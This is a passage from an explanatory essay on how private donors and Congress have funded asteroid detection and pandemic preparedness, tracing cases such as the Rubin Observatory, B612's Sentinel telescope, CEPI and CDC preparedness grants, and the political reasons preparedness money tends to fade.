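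The largest gift went to a telescope with many purposes besides finding asteroids. The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile, originally called the Large Synoptic Survey Telescope, repeatedly photographs the southern sky so that astronomers can study dark matter, dark energy and anything that moves or changes brightness. In January 2008, the Rubin Observatory project announced $20 million from a fund set up by the software developer Charles Simonyi and $10 million from Bill Gates. The money paid for the mirrors, which would take more than five years to make. Simonyi later told GeekWire that Gates had approached him about the telescope and that their gifts "got the ball rolling".

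Two years later, American astronomers ranked the telescope first among proposed large ground-based projects in their once-a-decade survey. NSF and the Department of Energy then provided more than $800 million, according to the Rubin Observatory. That is about $27 for every dollar from Simonyi and Gates.

The gifts do not deserve all the credit, because the 2008 announcement also lists NSF and Energy Department support for the design. The donors paid for an early start on the mirrors, one of the slowest parts. A committee comparing proposals might well prefer a telescope whose mirrors were already in production, but nobody has shown that this decided the ranking. The project still ran late, producing its first images in 2025 instead of 2014.

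The telescope may still turn out to be the best of these investments for planetary defense. The University of Washington (2026) reported more than 11,000 new asteroids in preliminary data, though only 33 were near-Earth objects. According to *The powerful new Rubin Observatory just found 11,000 new asteroids*, astronomers expect full operations to raise the known share of larger near-Earth objects from 40% to 70%.

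Simonyi's later gifts had a more direct link to public spending. In 2022 he pledged $1 million a year for ten years to support early-career researchers, and NSF matched it. He doubled his contribution the next year, and NSF matched that too. But NSF's money came from existing grant programmes, so astronomers might have received some of it anyway.

### The plan for Sentinel

The B612 Foundation tried to pay for an entire space mission. The astronauts Ed Lu and Rusty Schweickart founded it in 2002 with three others, including Clark Chapman, who had worked with Morrison on the expected death toll from impacts. They wanted to show that people could change an asteroid's orbit. One of their ideas was the gravity tractor, a spacecraft that would fly beside an asteroid and use its weak gravity to pull the asteroid slowly off course. According to the foundation's *Annual Progress Report 2017* (2017),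 B612 paid for a design study at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in 2008 and 2009, which found the idea feasible.

In June 2012 the foundation turned to detection and announced Sentinel, a space telescope. It would use the Venus-like orbit that NASA's 2003 team had thought necessary for a ten-year search. From there it would look outward towards Earth's orbit and find asteroids that appear too close to the Sun for telescopes on Earth to see.

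The Space Review reported that Sentinel would launch on a SpaceX rocket in 2017 or 2018 and might discover half a million near-Earth objects in five and a half years. At the end of 2025, NASA's catalogue still held fewer than 40,000. The foundation expected Sentinel to cost $450 million and planned to raise it all from donors. SpaceNews reported that the foundation compared the campaign to raising money for a museum or a university building.

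NASA agreed to help B612 but not to fund it. Under an agreement signed in May 2012, B612 could use the Deep Space Network, the large antennas NASA uses to communicate with distant spacecraft. NASA would also help plan the observations and analyse the data. In return, B612 would send its data to the Minor Planet Center, the international clearing house for asteroid observations, and consult NASA before announcing any significant finding. NASA's help, which Scientific American valued at roughly $30 million, was conditional on B612 meeting a series of development milestones.

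The agreement set a preliminary design review for October 2013, a critical design review for October 2014 and a launch for December 2016. In July 2014, Lindley Johnson, who ran NASA's asteroid programme, told an advisory group that B612 had met none of its milestones. B612 says in its own history that Sentinel passed its first major technical review in 2013. Both statements could be true if the agreement did not include that review.

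B612 raised far less than it needed for the Sentinel telescope. It declined to say how much it had raised for the project, but its tax filings show total revenue of about $1.2 million in 2012 and $1.6 million in 2013. It spent more than $1.5 million in 2013, partly on two employees and several consultants, and ended the year with less than $1 million in assets. At its 2013 revenue, the foundation would have needed about 280 years to pay for the telescope, even if it had spent nothing on anything else.

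NASA ended the agreement on August 13, 2015, after six months of discussions. It estimated that it had spent about $200,000 and 500 hours of staff time. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Terminates Space Act Agreement with B612 Foundation for Sentinel Spacecraft* reported that B612 planned to continue anyway. Lu said that funding for large private space projects had always been hard to secure and predict.

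By then Sentinel had a publicly funded rival. In September 2015, NASA chose five proposed missions for further study, including an infrared telescope called NEOCam. A B612 spokeswoman said the foundation had announced Sentinel only because nobody else was solving the problem, and that it would support anyone who did. In 2016, B612 stopped raising money for Sentinel and endorsed both NEOCam and the Rubin Observatory. NEOCam later became NEO Surveyor.

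### Why donors didn't pay for it

Protection from asteroids covers everyone, whether they give or not, so each potential donor can leave the cost to others. Economists call this free riding, and it is a standard argument for paying for such things through taxes. A museum donor, by contrast, gets a building that people can visit, often with the donor's name on it.

Sentinel also needed nearly all of its funding before it could find any asteroids. The Planetary Society could repair a camera for $3,799, and Simonyi and Gates could buy mirrors for a project whose other costs the government was likely to cover. B612 asked donors for $450 million, and no partner had committed to paying the rest if they gave only part of it.

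In its annual report, B612 attributes "many victories" to years of advocacy by the foundation, its partners and other scientists. Sentinel probably helped keep the idea of a space telescope in public view. But a team at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory developed NEOCam separately, and no independent account shows that Sentinel made NASA more willing to fund it. Sentinel could even have made NASA less willing, since a free telescope would have made a public one seem less urgent. NASA linked the timing of its termination notice to its yearly budget planning, which suggests officials wanted to know whether to count on Sentinel.

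The foundation then returned to demonstrations. It had been working with Caltech on synthetic tracking, a method for finding asteroids too faint to appear in a single picture. A telescope takes many short exposures, and a computer shifts each one to match an asteroid's possible motion before adding them together. If the assumed motion is right, the asteroid's light builds up in one place. In March 2017 the team turned an Earth-observation satellite to face away from the Earth and used the method to detect an asteroid dimmer than the background noise in any single image.

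Lu told SpaceNews that he hoped five to ten small satellites would use synthetic tracking to find objects under 140 m. He was fairly confident that Rubin and NEOCam would find the larger ones. Amateur astronomers now use the method too, and two of the Planetary Society's 2025 grants paid for computers to run it. B612 developed the technique with others, so it deserves only part of the credit for its spread.

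### Biosecurity before the anthrax letters

Biosecurity is the part of pandemic preparedness that deals mainly with deliberate or accidental releases of dangerous organisms. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation began a biosecurity programme in 2000 and spent $44.1 million on it, about $4 million a year, before closing it in 2010. Much of the money went to universities and policy centres that studied how the United States might respond to an attack.

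One of these was the Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense Studies. D. A. Henderson, who had led the worldwide campaign to eradicate smallpox, founded it in 1998. Its leading staff moved to the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center in 2003, and the group returned to Johns Hopkins in 2017 as the Center for Health Security.

Sloan says its programme is "credited with laying the foundation" for the field. The fullest history of the programme, *Preparing for Bioterrorism* (Gronvall, 2012), isn't independent either. Gronvall wrote it at the Pittsburgh centre and dedicated it to Ralph Gomory, who had run the foundation, and Paula Olsiewski, who had run the programme. Henderson wrote the foreword. Both knew the work well, but their centre had benefited from the programme.

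The timing makes it even harder to judge Sloan's effect. Sloan began paying researchers a year before the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters, so they were ready with advice when the government suddenly wanted it. But the government would have spent a great deal after the letters even without those researchers. Sloan more plausibly influenced how the government spent the money than how much it spent.

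Also in 2000, the trustees of the Carnegie Corporation of New York approved a group of grants to strengthen the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, which had no system for checking whether countries complied (Carnegie Corporation of New York, 2009). Negotiations continued to stall, and Carnegie had to redirect its efforts. Its original plan could succeed only if many governments agreed, whereas Sloan's researchers could help a single government as soon as it asked.

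### Exercises for officials

On June 22 and 23, 2001, the Hopkins centre and three partner organisations ran Dark Winter at Andrews Air Force Base near Washington. Former senior officials acted as members of the National Security Council during a simulated smallpox attack. Former senator Sam Nunn played the President, and Oklahoma's governor, Frank Keating, played himself.

The players had 12 million doses of vaccine and had to decide who should get them. At each of three meetings, the organisers told them how far the disease had spread. After two simulated weeks there were 16,000 cases in 25 states, 1,000 people had died and the vaccine was running out. The organisers projected that without effective control there could eventually be 3 million cases and 1 million deaths. They had assumed that each infected person would infect ten others, a number that several later studies of past outbreaks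 suggested was too high.

A House subcommittee held a hearing on Dark Winter in July 2001, the month after the exercise. In November the government ordered 155 million doses of smallpox vaccine, but the exercise may not have prompted the order, because the anthrax letters came in between. The CDC had also ordered 40 million doses in September 2000, so officials knew before the exercise that the stockpile was too small. Dark Winter may have helped them see how large the new order should be.

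Later exercises provide a better test. In May 2018 the same centre ran Clade X, in which former officials and a sitting member of Congress responded to a fictional engineered virus. For more than a year and a half afterwards, there was no outbreak on American soil and no large increase in preparedness money. In October 2019 the centre ran Event 201 with the Gates Foundation and the World Economic Forum, using a fictional coronavirus. The money arrived in 2020, after COVID-19 began to spread. Three exercises are too few to be sure, but they suggest that an exercise has little effect on budgets unless something frightening happens soon afterwards.

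### When one donor leaves

Nunn had founded the Nuclear Threat Initiative with the media owner Ted Turner in January 2001. Turner promised $250 million over five years, mostly for reducing the danger from nuclear weapons, but the group also worked on biological threats. It helped Israeli, Jordanian and Palestinian health officials share information about outbreaks. In 2019 the group, the Hopkins centre and the Economist Intelligence Unit published the Global Health Security Index, which ranked 195 countries by how well prepared they were. The United States ranked first but handled COVID-19 badly a few months later. An index can give officials a score to improve, but this one was a poor guide to performance in the pandemic.

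Private funding for biosecurity became scarce after Sloan left. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, later looked for other donors and knew of only one with a dedicated biosecurity programme, the Skoll Global Threats Fund. GiveWell estimated that Skoll had spent about $1.5 million on biosecurity in 2011, less than half of Sloan's annual average. Some of Skoll's money supported a project led by the Nuclear Threat Initiative.

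In 2013 GiveWell was deciding whether to recommend biosecurity to large donors. Coefficient Giving's *Paula Olsiewski, Program Director, Alfred P. Sloan Foundation* (2013) records that GiveWell staff interviewed Olsiewski that July about Sloan's work and the groups that remained. GiveWell's research led to a new programme at Open Philanthropy, a funder that grew out of GiveWell and is now called Coefficient Giving. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave the Hopkins centre $16 million over three years, more than a third of what Sloan had spent on the whole field in eleven years.

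So a second private donor, rather than the government, filled much of the gap the first had left. Federal agencies paid for the expensive parts of biodefence, such as vaccines and stockpiles, but independent policy research still depended heavily on philanthropy. That may be partly a good thing, because researchers may hesitate to criticise an agency that funds them. But it also means the research could lose funding if one donor's priorities change.

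### CEPI and the governments that joined

The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) had public and private donors from the start. It pays for vaccines against diseases that companies have little commercial reason to work on, because outbreaks are rare or mostly affect poor countries. Researchers had worked on Ebola vaccines for years before the 2014 epidemic in West Africa, but none was ready when it began. The governments of Norway and India, the Gates Foundation, the British medical charity Wellcome and the World Economic Forum set up CEPI to develop other vaccines further before they were needed.

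CEPI launched in January 2017 with $460 million from Germany, Japan, Norway, the Gates Foundation and Wellcome. The two foundations promised $100 million each, together about 43% of the total. Governments that joined could share the cost of many vaccine projects without choosing or managing each one themselves. The foundations' money let CEPI start before most governments had decided whether to take part.

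The early spending proved useful. In 2018, CEPI began supporting work at Oxford University on a vaccine against MERS, a disease caused by another coronavirus. The Oxford team later used the same technology against COVID-19. In January 2020, less than two weeks after scientists published the new virus's genome, CEPI announced funding for three vaccine projects, including one at Moderna. Governments then contributed far more than before. Britain alone promised £250 million that March.

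Interest in funding CEPI faded quickly. CEPI asked for $3.5 billion for its next five-year plan, but at a London summit in March 2022, only two years after the start of the pandemic, donors pledged a little over $1.5 billion, less than half of that. Gates and Wellcome had promised $150 million each. Their combined share was down to about 20%, so governments had taken over more of the cost.

The link between private and public money is much easier to establish for CEPI than for Sloan or Dark Winter, because governments paid into the same fund. It is still unclear how much of the government money was new, since a government might have spent the same amount on vaccines at home or through another international body.

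The United States was not among CEPI's first contributors, but Congress later funded it through the State Department's budget. In 2026 that support still depended on a yearly decision. KFF's *Senate Committee on Appropriations Releases FY 2027 Department of State, Foreign Operations* (2026) reports that the bill Senate appropriators released on November 16 would make money for CEPI and the vaccine alliance Gavi available for only one year. The main American HIV programme would have five years to use its money, and most other global health programmes would have two.

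That limit matters when appropriations are late. If the fiscal 2027 bill became law in late January, as the bill funding NASA did the year before, the State Department would have about eight months to commit the money before it lapsed. An administration that didn't want to support CEPI could let the money lapse by not committing it in time.

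## How outbreaks bring emergency money and why it fades

CEPI's donors lost interest within about two years of the start of COVID-19. In 2017 the World Bank had already named this pattern "panic and neglect", in which governments spend heavily when a serious outbreak occurs and stop paying for preparedness once the outbreak leaves the news. Think Global Health, a website linked to the Council on Foreign Relations, quotes the World Bank's description and gives an estimate that preparedness received $6.5 billion of international health aid between 1990 and 2021, less than one cent of every dollar.

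### From the first alarm to the layoffs

An outbreak can initially reduce money for preparedness, because health officials have to respond with whatever funds they already have. In 2016, while Congress debated Zika funding, the CDC took money from its Ebola work and from grants to state and local health departments to fight the mosquito-borne virus, which causes birth defects. Congress eventually provided $1.1 billion, but by then the mosquito season had ended in much of the country, according to KFF Health News' *Public Health Experts Worry About Boom-Bust Cycle of Support*.

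Once Congress passes an emergency supplemental, health departments hire staff and buy supplies. *The Impact of Chronic Underfunding on America's Public Health System* (McKillop and Lieberman, 2024) points out that Congress often restricts this money to specific response work. For example, a department can hire people to trace the contacts of infected patients but may not be able to replace an old computer system. McKillop and Lieberman work for Trust for America's Health, a group that campaigns for larger public health budgets and publishes many of the figures on this subject.

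Emergency money runs out when agencies have spent it or its legal deadline passes, and Congress sometimes takes it back earlier. In June 2023, the law that suspended the federal debt limit also cancelled about $13.2 billion in pandemic response money. The same law capped regular spending for two years, which made it harder to move emergency staff onto the regular budget.

An administration can also try to end grants early. *Ready or Not* (McKillop, Farberman and Lieberman, 2026) reports that in March 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services announced it would withdraw about $11.4 billion in COVID-era grants run by the CDC. Most of the money was for disease tracking and laboratories. Courts blocked the terminations for the states that sued, but not for other recipients. In *Public Health Infrastructure in Crisis* (McKillop, Lieberman and Farberman, 2025), Katherine Wells, who runs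 the health department in Lubbock, Texas, says that with six months' notice she could have looked for ways to keep the work going.

When Mysheika Roberts, now the health commissioner of Columbus, Ohio, started at the city's health department in 2006, a federal preparedness grant paid for more than 20 staff. When COVID-19 arrived, it paid for about 10. Relief money then let the department hire again, but the new staff had to report cases through a state computer system older than the iPhone. They had several pages of questions to complete for each patient, and the city could have 500 cases a day. State officials had wanted to replace the system for years but lacked the money and political support.

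Seattle's health department used to hold drills for vaccinating large numbers of people, but it stopped when the funding that followed the September 11 attacks ran out.

Problems beyond federal grants also weakened public health departments. KFF Health News and the Associated Press found that state spending on public health departments fell by 16% per person between 2010 and 2019, and spending on local departments fell by 18%. At least 38,000 state and local public health jobs disappeared between the 2008 recession and 2019. Harassment and exhaustion also drove officials out during the pandemic, and steadier federal funding might not have prevented those departures.

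### Six rounds of emergency money

The table below shows the time between the first public warning and the President signing the first emergency law. The last column roughly classifies the money as response or preparedness based on what the laws paid for, because Congress didn't divide it that way.

| Outbreak | First alarm | First emergency law | Delay | Sum | Share for future preparedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
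| Anthrax letters | October 4, 2001 | January 10, 2002 | 14 weeks | About $2.5 billion for health | Most: about $1 billion for health departments and hospitals, and $1.1 billion for the stockpile and smallpox vaccine |
| Avian flu (H5N1) | January 2004 | December 30, 2005 | About 2 years | $6.1 billion in two laws | Nearly all, because no pandemic followed |
| H1N1 flu | April 21, 2009 | June 24, 2009 | 9 weeks | $7.7 billion | Small; most was for fighting the current pandemic |
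| Ebola | March 23, 2014 | December 16, 2014 | 38 weeks | $5.4 billion | About $600 million to help other countries detect outbreaks, plus smaller sums for American hospitals |
| Zika | February 1, 2016 | September 29, 2016 | 34 weeks | $1.1 billion | Small, mainly vaccine research |
| COVID-19 | December 31, 2019 | March 6, 2020 | 9 weeks | $8.3 billion at first, then trillions, mostly economic relief | Small, though it included several billion dollars for health departments' staff and data systems |

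The delays vary much less when counted from the disease's arrival on the American mainland. Congress passed the Ebola money 11 weeks after doctors diagnosed the first case in the United States. It passed the Zika money nine weeks after officials confirmed that mosquitoes in Florida were spreading the virus, and the first COVID-19 money about six weeks after the first American case. Congress had passed no emergency law for Ebola or Zika during the earlier months of warnings from abroad.

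Avian flu is the important exception, because Congress voted for the money before any American had caught the H5N1 virus. The White House had published a national strategy and asked for $7.1 billion in November 2005, two months after Hurricane Katrina exposed how badly prepared the government was for a different kind of disaster. Almost all the money Congress approved went to vaccines, antiviral drugs and planning for a possible pandemic. This shows that Congress can pay for preparedness in advance, although in this case it used one-time money.

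One-time money can still leave something useful behind. When H1N1 arrived in 2009, the CDC sent states antiviral drugs from a stockpile that the avian flu money had helped to fill. After COVID-19, relief money paid for much of a CDC grant programme to strengthen health departments. McKillop and Lieberman report that the CDC expected to award about $5 billion through it by November 2027.

International donors followed a similar pattern after Ebola, though the evidence is limited. Brookings' *Preparing for pandemics such as coronavirus* (2020) describes a study of donor spending on health work that benefits many countries, including vaccine research and preparedness. This spending rose from $5.9 billion in 2013 to $7.3 billion in 2015, mainly because donors paid more for epidemics, and then slipped to $7.0 billion in 2017, still well above its 2013 level. Its share of all health aid fell from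 29% to 24% between 2015 and 2017, mostly because other health aid grew. The researchers say that donors did not keep up their pandemic funding in particular, but with only three years of data it is hard to tell a lasting decline from an ordinary fluctuation.

### What happened to the regular grants

Two federal grants pay for much of the routine preparedness work outside Washington. The CDC's Public Health Emergency Preparedness programme funds health departments, and the Hospital Preparedness Program funds local coalitions of hospitals, ambulance services and other health organisations.

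The CDC grants and the hospital programme both grew out of the response to the 2001 attacks. The emergency law of January 2002 funded most of the first year's CDC grants, and Congress then moved the CDC programme into the regular budget. The panic over anthrax therefore created programmes that still exist more than twenty years later, but their budgets have shrunk. Homeland Security Today's *States' Public Health Emergency Preparedness Impacted By Budget Cuts* gives the peaks and the fiscal 2016 levels, and CDC budget tables give the latest figure for the agency's own grants. The hospital programme received $305 million in fiscal 2024, and a full-year continuing resolution kept it at about that level in 2025.

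| Fiscal year | CDC grants | In 2025 dollars | Hospital programme | In 2025 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 (CDC peak) | $940 million | $1,680 million | – | – |
| 2004 (hospital peak) | – | – | $515 million | $880 million |
| 2016 | $651 million | $870 million | $255 million | $340 million |
| 2025 | $735 million | $735 million | $305 million | $305 million |

In nominal dollars, the CDC grants fell by 22% from their peak and the hospital programme by 41%. Adjusted for consumer price inflation, they fell by 56% and 65%. Columbus lost half its grant-paid staff, which is roughly what one would expect from cuts of this size, although the city's share also depended on how Ohio divided its money.

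Comparing later funding with the peak exaggerates the decline somewhat, because new programmes have start-up costs such as laboratory equipment. Measuring from 2016 avoids this problem. Since then, both grants have risen in nominal dollars but more slowly than prices, so the CDC grants have lost another 16% of their buying power and the hospital programme about 11%.

COVID-19 killed more than a million Americans and brought health departments tens of billions of dollars in emergency money, but it did little to increase the regular grants. Lake County News gives the CDC programme's fiscal 2017 budget as $667 million, not counting one-time money for Ebola and Zika. By 2025 that budget had risen by 10%, while prices had risen by about 31%. The CDC's wider budget had also been slow to rise after earlier outbreaks. The Congressional Research Service's *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention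 (CDC) Funding Overview* puts the agency's core public health funding between about $6.5 billion and $8 billion from fiscal 2011 to 2021, before adjusting for inflation. It rose in 2022 and 2023, then levelled off.

Funding for individual states also changed from year to year. *Public Health Preparedness: Mobilizing State by State* lists Alabama's award as $15.6 million in fiscal 2003 and $12.9 million in 2004, a cut of 17%. The award then rose for two years and fell to $13.0 million in 2007. A department that hired permanent staff after a large award could soon be unable to pay them.

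Even a well-informed supporter would struggle to tell Congress exactly how such cuts affect preparedness. In *Public Health Preparedness* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined both grants. To receive the CDC money, health departments must complete 34 activities over five years, including a risk assessment and an exercise for a large biological incident. The federal government also lists 15 capabilities that a prepared department should have, such as large-scale testing for new pathogens, but it does not collect or analyse information on whether departments have them.

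Better records might not settle how much preparedness funding helps, because the usual measures may miss what matters most in a pandemic. Think Global Health describes research comparing countries during COVID-19, which found that traditional measures of preparedness, such as health-care capacity, had no meaningful link to how countries fared. Trust in government was more closely related to infections and vaccine uptake. Laboratories may still be useful, but these findings weaken any claim that a given increase in grants would have prevented a given number of deaths.

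### Why research lasted longer

NIH spending on biodefense research, which studies pathogens that someone might use as weapons, also grew after the anthrax letters, from about $50 million in fiscal 2001 to more than $1.5 billion in fiscal 2003. Its National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID) leads most of this work. Some of the money paid for new laboratories, a one-time cost, but Congress kept the research in the regular budget, and it was still receiving more than $1 billion a year in the mid-2010s.

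NIAID increasingly combined biodefense with research on naturally emerging diseases, so figures for biodefense alone are hard to compare over time. The institute's total regular budget is a more consistent measure up to fiscal 2025, although it also covers HIV, allergies and many other conditions.

| Fiscal year | NIAID budget | In 2025 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | $2.1 billion | $3.7 billion |
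| 2004 | $4.3 billion | $7.3 billion |
| 2015 | $4.4 billion | $6.0 billion |
| 2025 | $6.6 billion | $6.6 billion |

The institute's budget also fell by nearly a fifth after inflation between 2004 and 2015, but unlike the preparedness grants, it then recovered much of the loss. Adjusted for inflation, its 2025 budget was about 10% below the 2004 level but still about 75% above the level before the attacks.

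One likely reason is that the research had other uses. Work on how the immune system responds to anthrax or smallpox can also help with ordinary infections, so NIAID could still justify it when the fear of bioterrorism faded. NIAID was also part of the NIH, a large agency with strong support in both parties. Congress raised the NIH's budget repeatedly from fiscal 2016, and NIAID benefited along with the other institutes. The state grants, by contrast, came from the CDC, whose core budget was barely growing.

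Research grants also usually last several years, even though Congress votes the money annually. A sharp cut would force the NIH to end projects early or turn away almost all new applicants, and universities would complain. Wide distribution alone can't explain the difference, because the preparedness grants go to every state and still shrank. These reasons fit the figures, but comparing two kinds of programme can't show how much each reason mattered.

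### When a disaster gets Congress's attention

The political scientist Thomas Birkland studied why some disasters lead to new policies in *After Disaster* (1997). He used the term "focusing events" for sudden, rare and harmful events that the public and policymakers learn about at almost the same time. He compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents using records of congressional hearings and testimony.

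Congress discussed earthquakes and hurricanes differently. Earthquake scientists and engineers were already organised and had proposals for research and safer buildings, which they could promote at hearings after earthquakes. No comparable group of experts pressed for prevention after hurricanes, and Congress talked mostly about relief.

Birkland's account fits the timing of the emergency laws well. Congress did not approve emergency money for Ebola as the epidemic grew in West Africa, but did so soon after cases appeared in the United States. The account also helps explain why a large share of the anthrax money went to preparedness, because biosecurity researchers already had plans for stockpiles and stronger health departments. Avian flu fits less well, unless Hurricane Katrina counts as the event that made Congress act on an unrelated danger.

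The theory explains much less about what happens afterwards. A focusing event can put a problem before Congress, but yearly funding continues only if Congress keeps approving it after other problems have taken over the agenda. An explanation of why the money fades must therefore also cover what politicians gain by continuing to provide it.

### What voters reward

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested whether presidents gain votes by spending on disasters. They combined election results, federal spending and storm, flood and earthquake damage for American counties across the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. Their main model was:

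V = β₁ × damage + β₂ × relief + β₃ × preparedness + β₄ × previous V + county effect + year effect

V is the share of a county's vote won by the President's party. Relief means help after a disaster, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, and preparedness means work done beforehand, such as flood control. The model measures both as the logarithm of dollars per person over the three years before an election, so that a few very large payments don't dominate the result. The county effect removes the influence of anything about a county that stayed the same, and the year effect removes the influence of national conditions such as economic growth. In effect, the model tests whether the President's party did unusually well in counties that had recently received unusually large sums.

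Increasing relief spending from $1 to $10 per person raised the party's share of a county's vote by about 0.8 percentage points, or roughly one additional vote for every $27,000 in relief. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes. The estimate was slightly negative, and the 95% confidence interval rules out a benefit larger than about a sixth of that from relief.

The preparedness spending that voters ignored was valuable. Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar of it prevented about $7 of damage during the next presidential term and about $15 in total, after allowing for interest and wear. The $7 figure is uncertain, with a 95% range of roughly $1.60 to $13, but even the low end exceeds the cost. Yet between 1985 and 2004 the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and only $195 million on preparedness. The $15 figure is an average, so additional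 projects would return less if officials had already chosen the best ones.

The two researchers then looked for the reason. Voters responded about as strongly to relief from the whole three years as to relief from the final year, so short memories were not the main problem. Larger preparedness projects did no better with voters than small ones. Relief won votes when it was paid directly to individuals, but not when it funded shared benefits such as clearing debris. Only 0.4% of preparedness money went to individuals, which was too little to show whether voters would reward preparedness money they received personally.

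That last finding makes the study harder to apply to pandemics. The study fits the decline of the preparedness grants, which pay for laboratories and planners that most people never see. But most emergency money for public health also buys shared benefits, such as vaccines and disease tracking, and the study gives no reason to expect that voters will reward those. Congress may pass emergency funding mainly because it fears blame for doing nothing. After Hurricane Katrina, the government sent more than $94.8 billion in relief to the Gulf Coast, but the President's party still suffered heavy losses in the next two elections, which suggests that blame can be powerful. The voting results also can't explain why research did better than grants, since few voters see the benefits of either.

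The study has other limits. Counties that had supported the President's party received more relief. Healy and Malhotra adjusted for earlier votes, but a President who sends money to a county may also visit it or help it in ways the data don't record. The study covers natural disasters and presidential elections, whereas Congress decides the size of the preparedness grants. The same analysis of Senate elections produced estimates too imprecise to support a firm conclusion.

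Katrina also shows how a disaster can temporarily change what voters want. In 2006, Californians approved $4.1 billion in bonds for flood control, mostly to protect the Central Valley. Experts had warned about the valley's weak levees before the hurricane, but large-scale action came only afterwards. Even in Los Angeles County, which would gain little directly, 67% voted for the measure. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents named flood defences as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding, but by mid-2008 only 2% of the city's voters named them as the top concern. The two surveys asked different questions, so the real fall was probably smaller, and some residents may have worried less because repairs had begun.

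More recent research is somewhat more hopeful. A study summarised in Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) found that people opposed this spending mainly because they lacked information or were misinformed about its advantages over relief, not because they lacked personal experience of disasters. An earlier federal programme, Project Impact, had made preparedness unusually visible by giving 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million and involving local businesses and leaders. The President's party did 1.9 points better in those communities' counties than elsewhere, measured by the change in its vote share from 1996 to 2000. Healy and Malhotra treat this as only suggestive, because the chosen communities may have differed from the rest in other ways. The next administration cancelled the programme in February 2001, on the day an earthquake struck the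 Seattle area, where people credited the programme with limiting the damage.

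## Targets and duties written into law

Supporters of preparedness who can't count on voters can try to get a duty written into law, where it stays after public interest fades. The duty brings no money, and an agency that falls short for lack of funds is rarely penalized. But a law can settle who is responsible, so officials can't easily leave the job to somebody else, and it can require them to tell Congress what the work would cost. If the law includes a number and a date, anyone can check whether the agency is on course to meet the target.

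Congress passed the main planetary defense law, the Brown Act, in December 2005 and the main pandemic preparedness law, PAHPA, in December 2006, but the two laws are structured very differently.

### Two early requests from the House

On March 23, 1989, an asteroid now called Asclepius passed within about 400,000 miles of Earth. *Dealing with the Threat of an Asteroid Striking the Earth* (1990), by the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics, put the asteroid's diameter at between a fifth and half a mile (roughly 300 to 800 m). The institute, a professional society for aerospace engineers, wanted studies of how to find such objects faster and how to stop one, and took these ideas to the House science committee. The resulting request for studies appeared in NASA's 1990 authorization bill, according to the agency's 1992 Spaceguard report.

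The committee asked for two workshops. One would define a programme for "dramatically increasing the detection rate" of asteroids that cross the Earth's orbit, and the other would study how to deflect or destroy them. The committee suggested that NASA finish within a year of the bill's passage, but did not specify an amount of money or how many asteroids to find.

Morrison (1999), in *Death of US Congressman George E. Brown*, reprints the request and says it was enacted in the bill, though he dates it to 1991. The wording ("The Committee therefore directs") is more typical of a committee report than of a statute. The difference hardly mattered because two workshops cost little. NASA held both, and the first produced the Spaceguard plan.

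Morrison gives much of the credit to George Brown, a California Democrat with a physics degree who chaired the committee for part of this period. At a hearing in March 1993, Brown admitted that no constituent had ever died in an asteroid impact. He still thought Congress should keep asking about the subject, because this might push the administration to act.

Nobody had yet told NASA to carry out the survey that the workshop described. In July 1994, fragments of comet Shoemaker–Levy 9 struck Jupiter. By August 3, Brown's committee had reported a NASA authorization bill, and the House version required NASA to "identify and catalogue within 10 years" all comets and asteroids above 1 km that cross the Earth's orbit. The provision applied only "to the extent practicable" and came with no money. Nobody could prove that a survey had found every such object, as the provision required.

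That language never became law. But the committee had also asked NASA for a plan, which a working group led by Eugene Shoemaker, one of the comet's discoverers, delivered in June 1995. The group proposed finding 90% of near-Earth asteroids larger than 1 km within ten years. This target was much more useful than the House's because astronomers can check it against an estimate of the total population.

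### Was the 1998 goal a law?

Sources disagree about how the 90% target became official. Evidence from 1998 suggests that NASA committed to it under pressure, but SpacePolicyOnline's *Planetary Decadal Embraces Planetary Defense, Endorses NEO Surveyor* reports that Congress "directed" NASA that year to meet it.

NASA's Carl Pilcher told a House hearing on May 21, 1998, that the agency was committed to the goal and had put it in its strategic plan, according to *Asteroids*, a NASA summary of the hearing. Clark Chapman, who also testified, wrote less than three weeks later that the goal came from Shoemaker's group and that NASA had "recently adopted" it (Chapman (1998), in *Response to Congress for an NEO Action Plan*). The Christian Science Monitor's *If Asteroids Drop In, Will We See Them Coming?* also called it NASA's goal. Congress passed no NASA authorization that year.

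House members pressed NASA hard to spend more on finding asteroids. Dana Rohrabacher, the California Republican who chaired the hearing, complained that NASA could find $50 million for the Vice President's project to transmit pictures of the Earth, but not a few million dollars to search for asteroids. Pilcher replied that NASA had doubled the search budget to $3 million a year and would keep it at least that high. Another witness, Gregory Canavan of Los Alamos National Laboratory, thought the funding was still a third to a half too low. Representative Ralph Hall said the hearing would be a waste of time unless it led to action, and he and Rohrabacher told each witness to write a two-page plan.

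NASA fell a little short of the goal by the 2008 deadline. Spaceflight Now's *Panel* reported that by 2002 astronomers had found 603 of roughly 1,000 large objects, at a cost to NASA of about $4 million a year. NASA announced in 2011 that it had passed 90%, and by July 2014 the count was 862, or about 95%.

NASA also had some luck, because the target group turned out to be smaller than first thought. In 1998 The Christian Science Monitor put it at 2,000 to 3,000 objects, but by 2002 the estimate was about 1,000. Finding 90% of 2,000 would have meant finding 1,800, about twice as many as astronomers now think exist. Better data had lowered the estimate, so the same few million dollars a year could find a much larger share of the objects.

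### The Brown Act

Rohrabacher then wanted NASA to look for smaller objects. In May 2005 he told the science committee that the asteroid 2004 MN4, now called Apophis, would pass within a tenth of the Moon's distance from Earth in 2029, and that a similar asteroid could flatten an area the size of Texas if it struck. Astronomers had worked out the asteroid's path the previous December.

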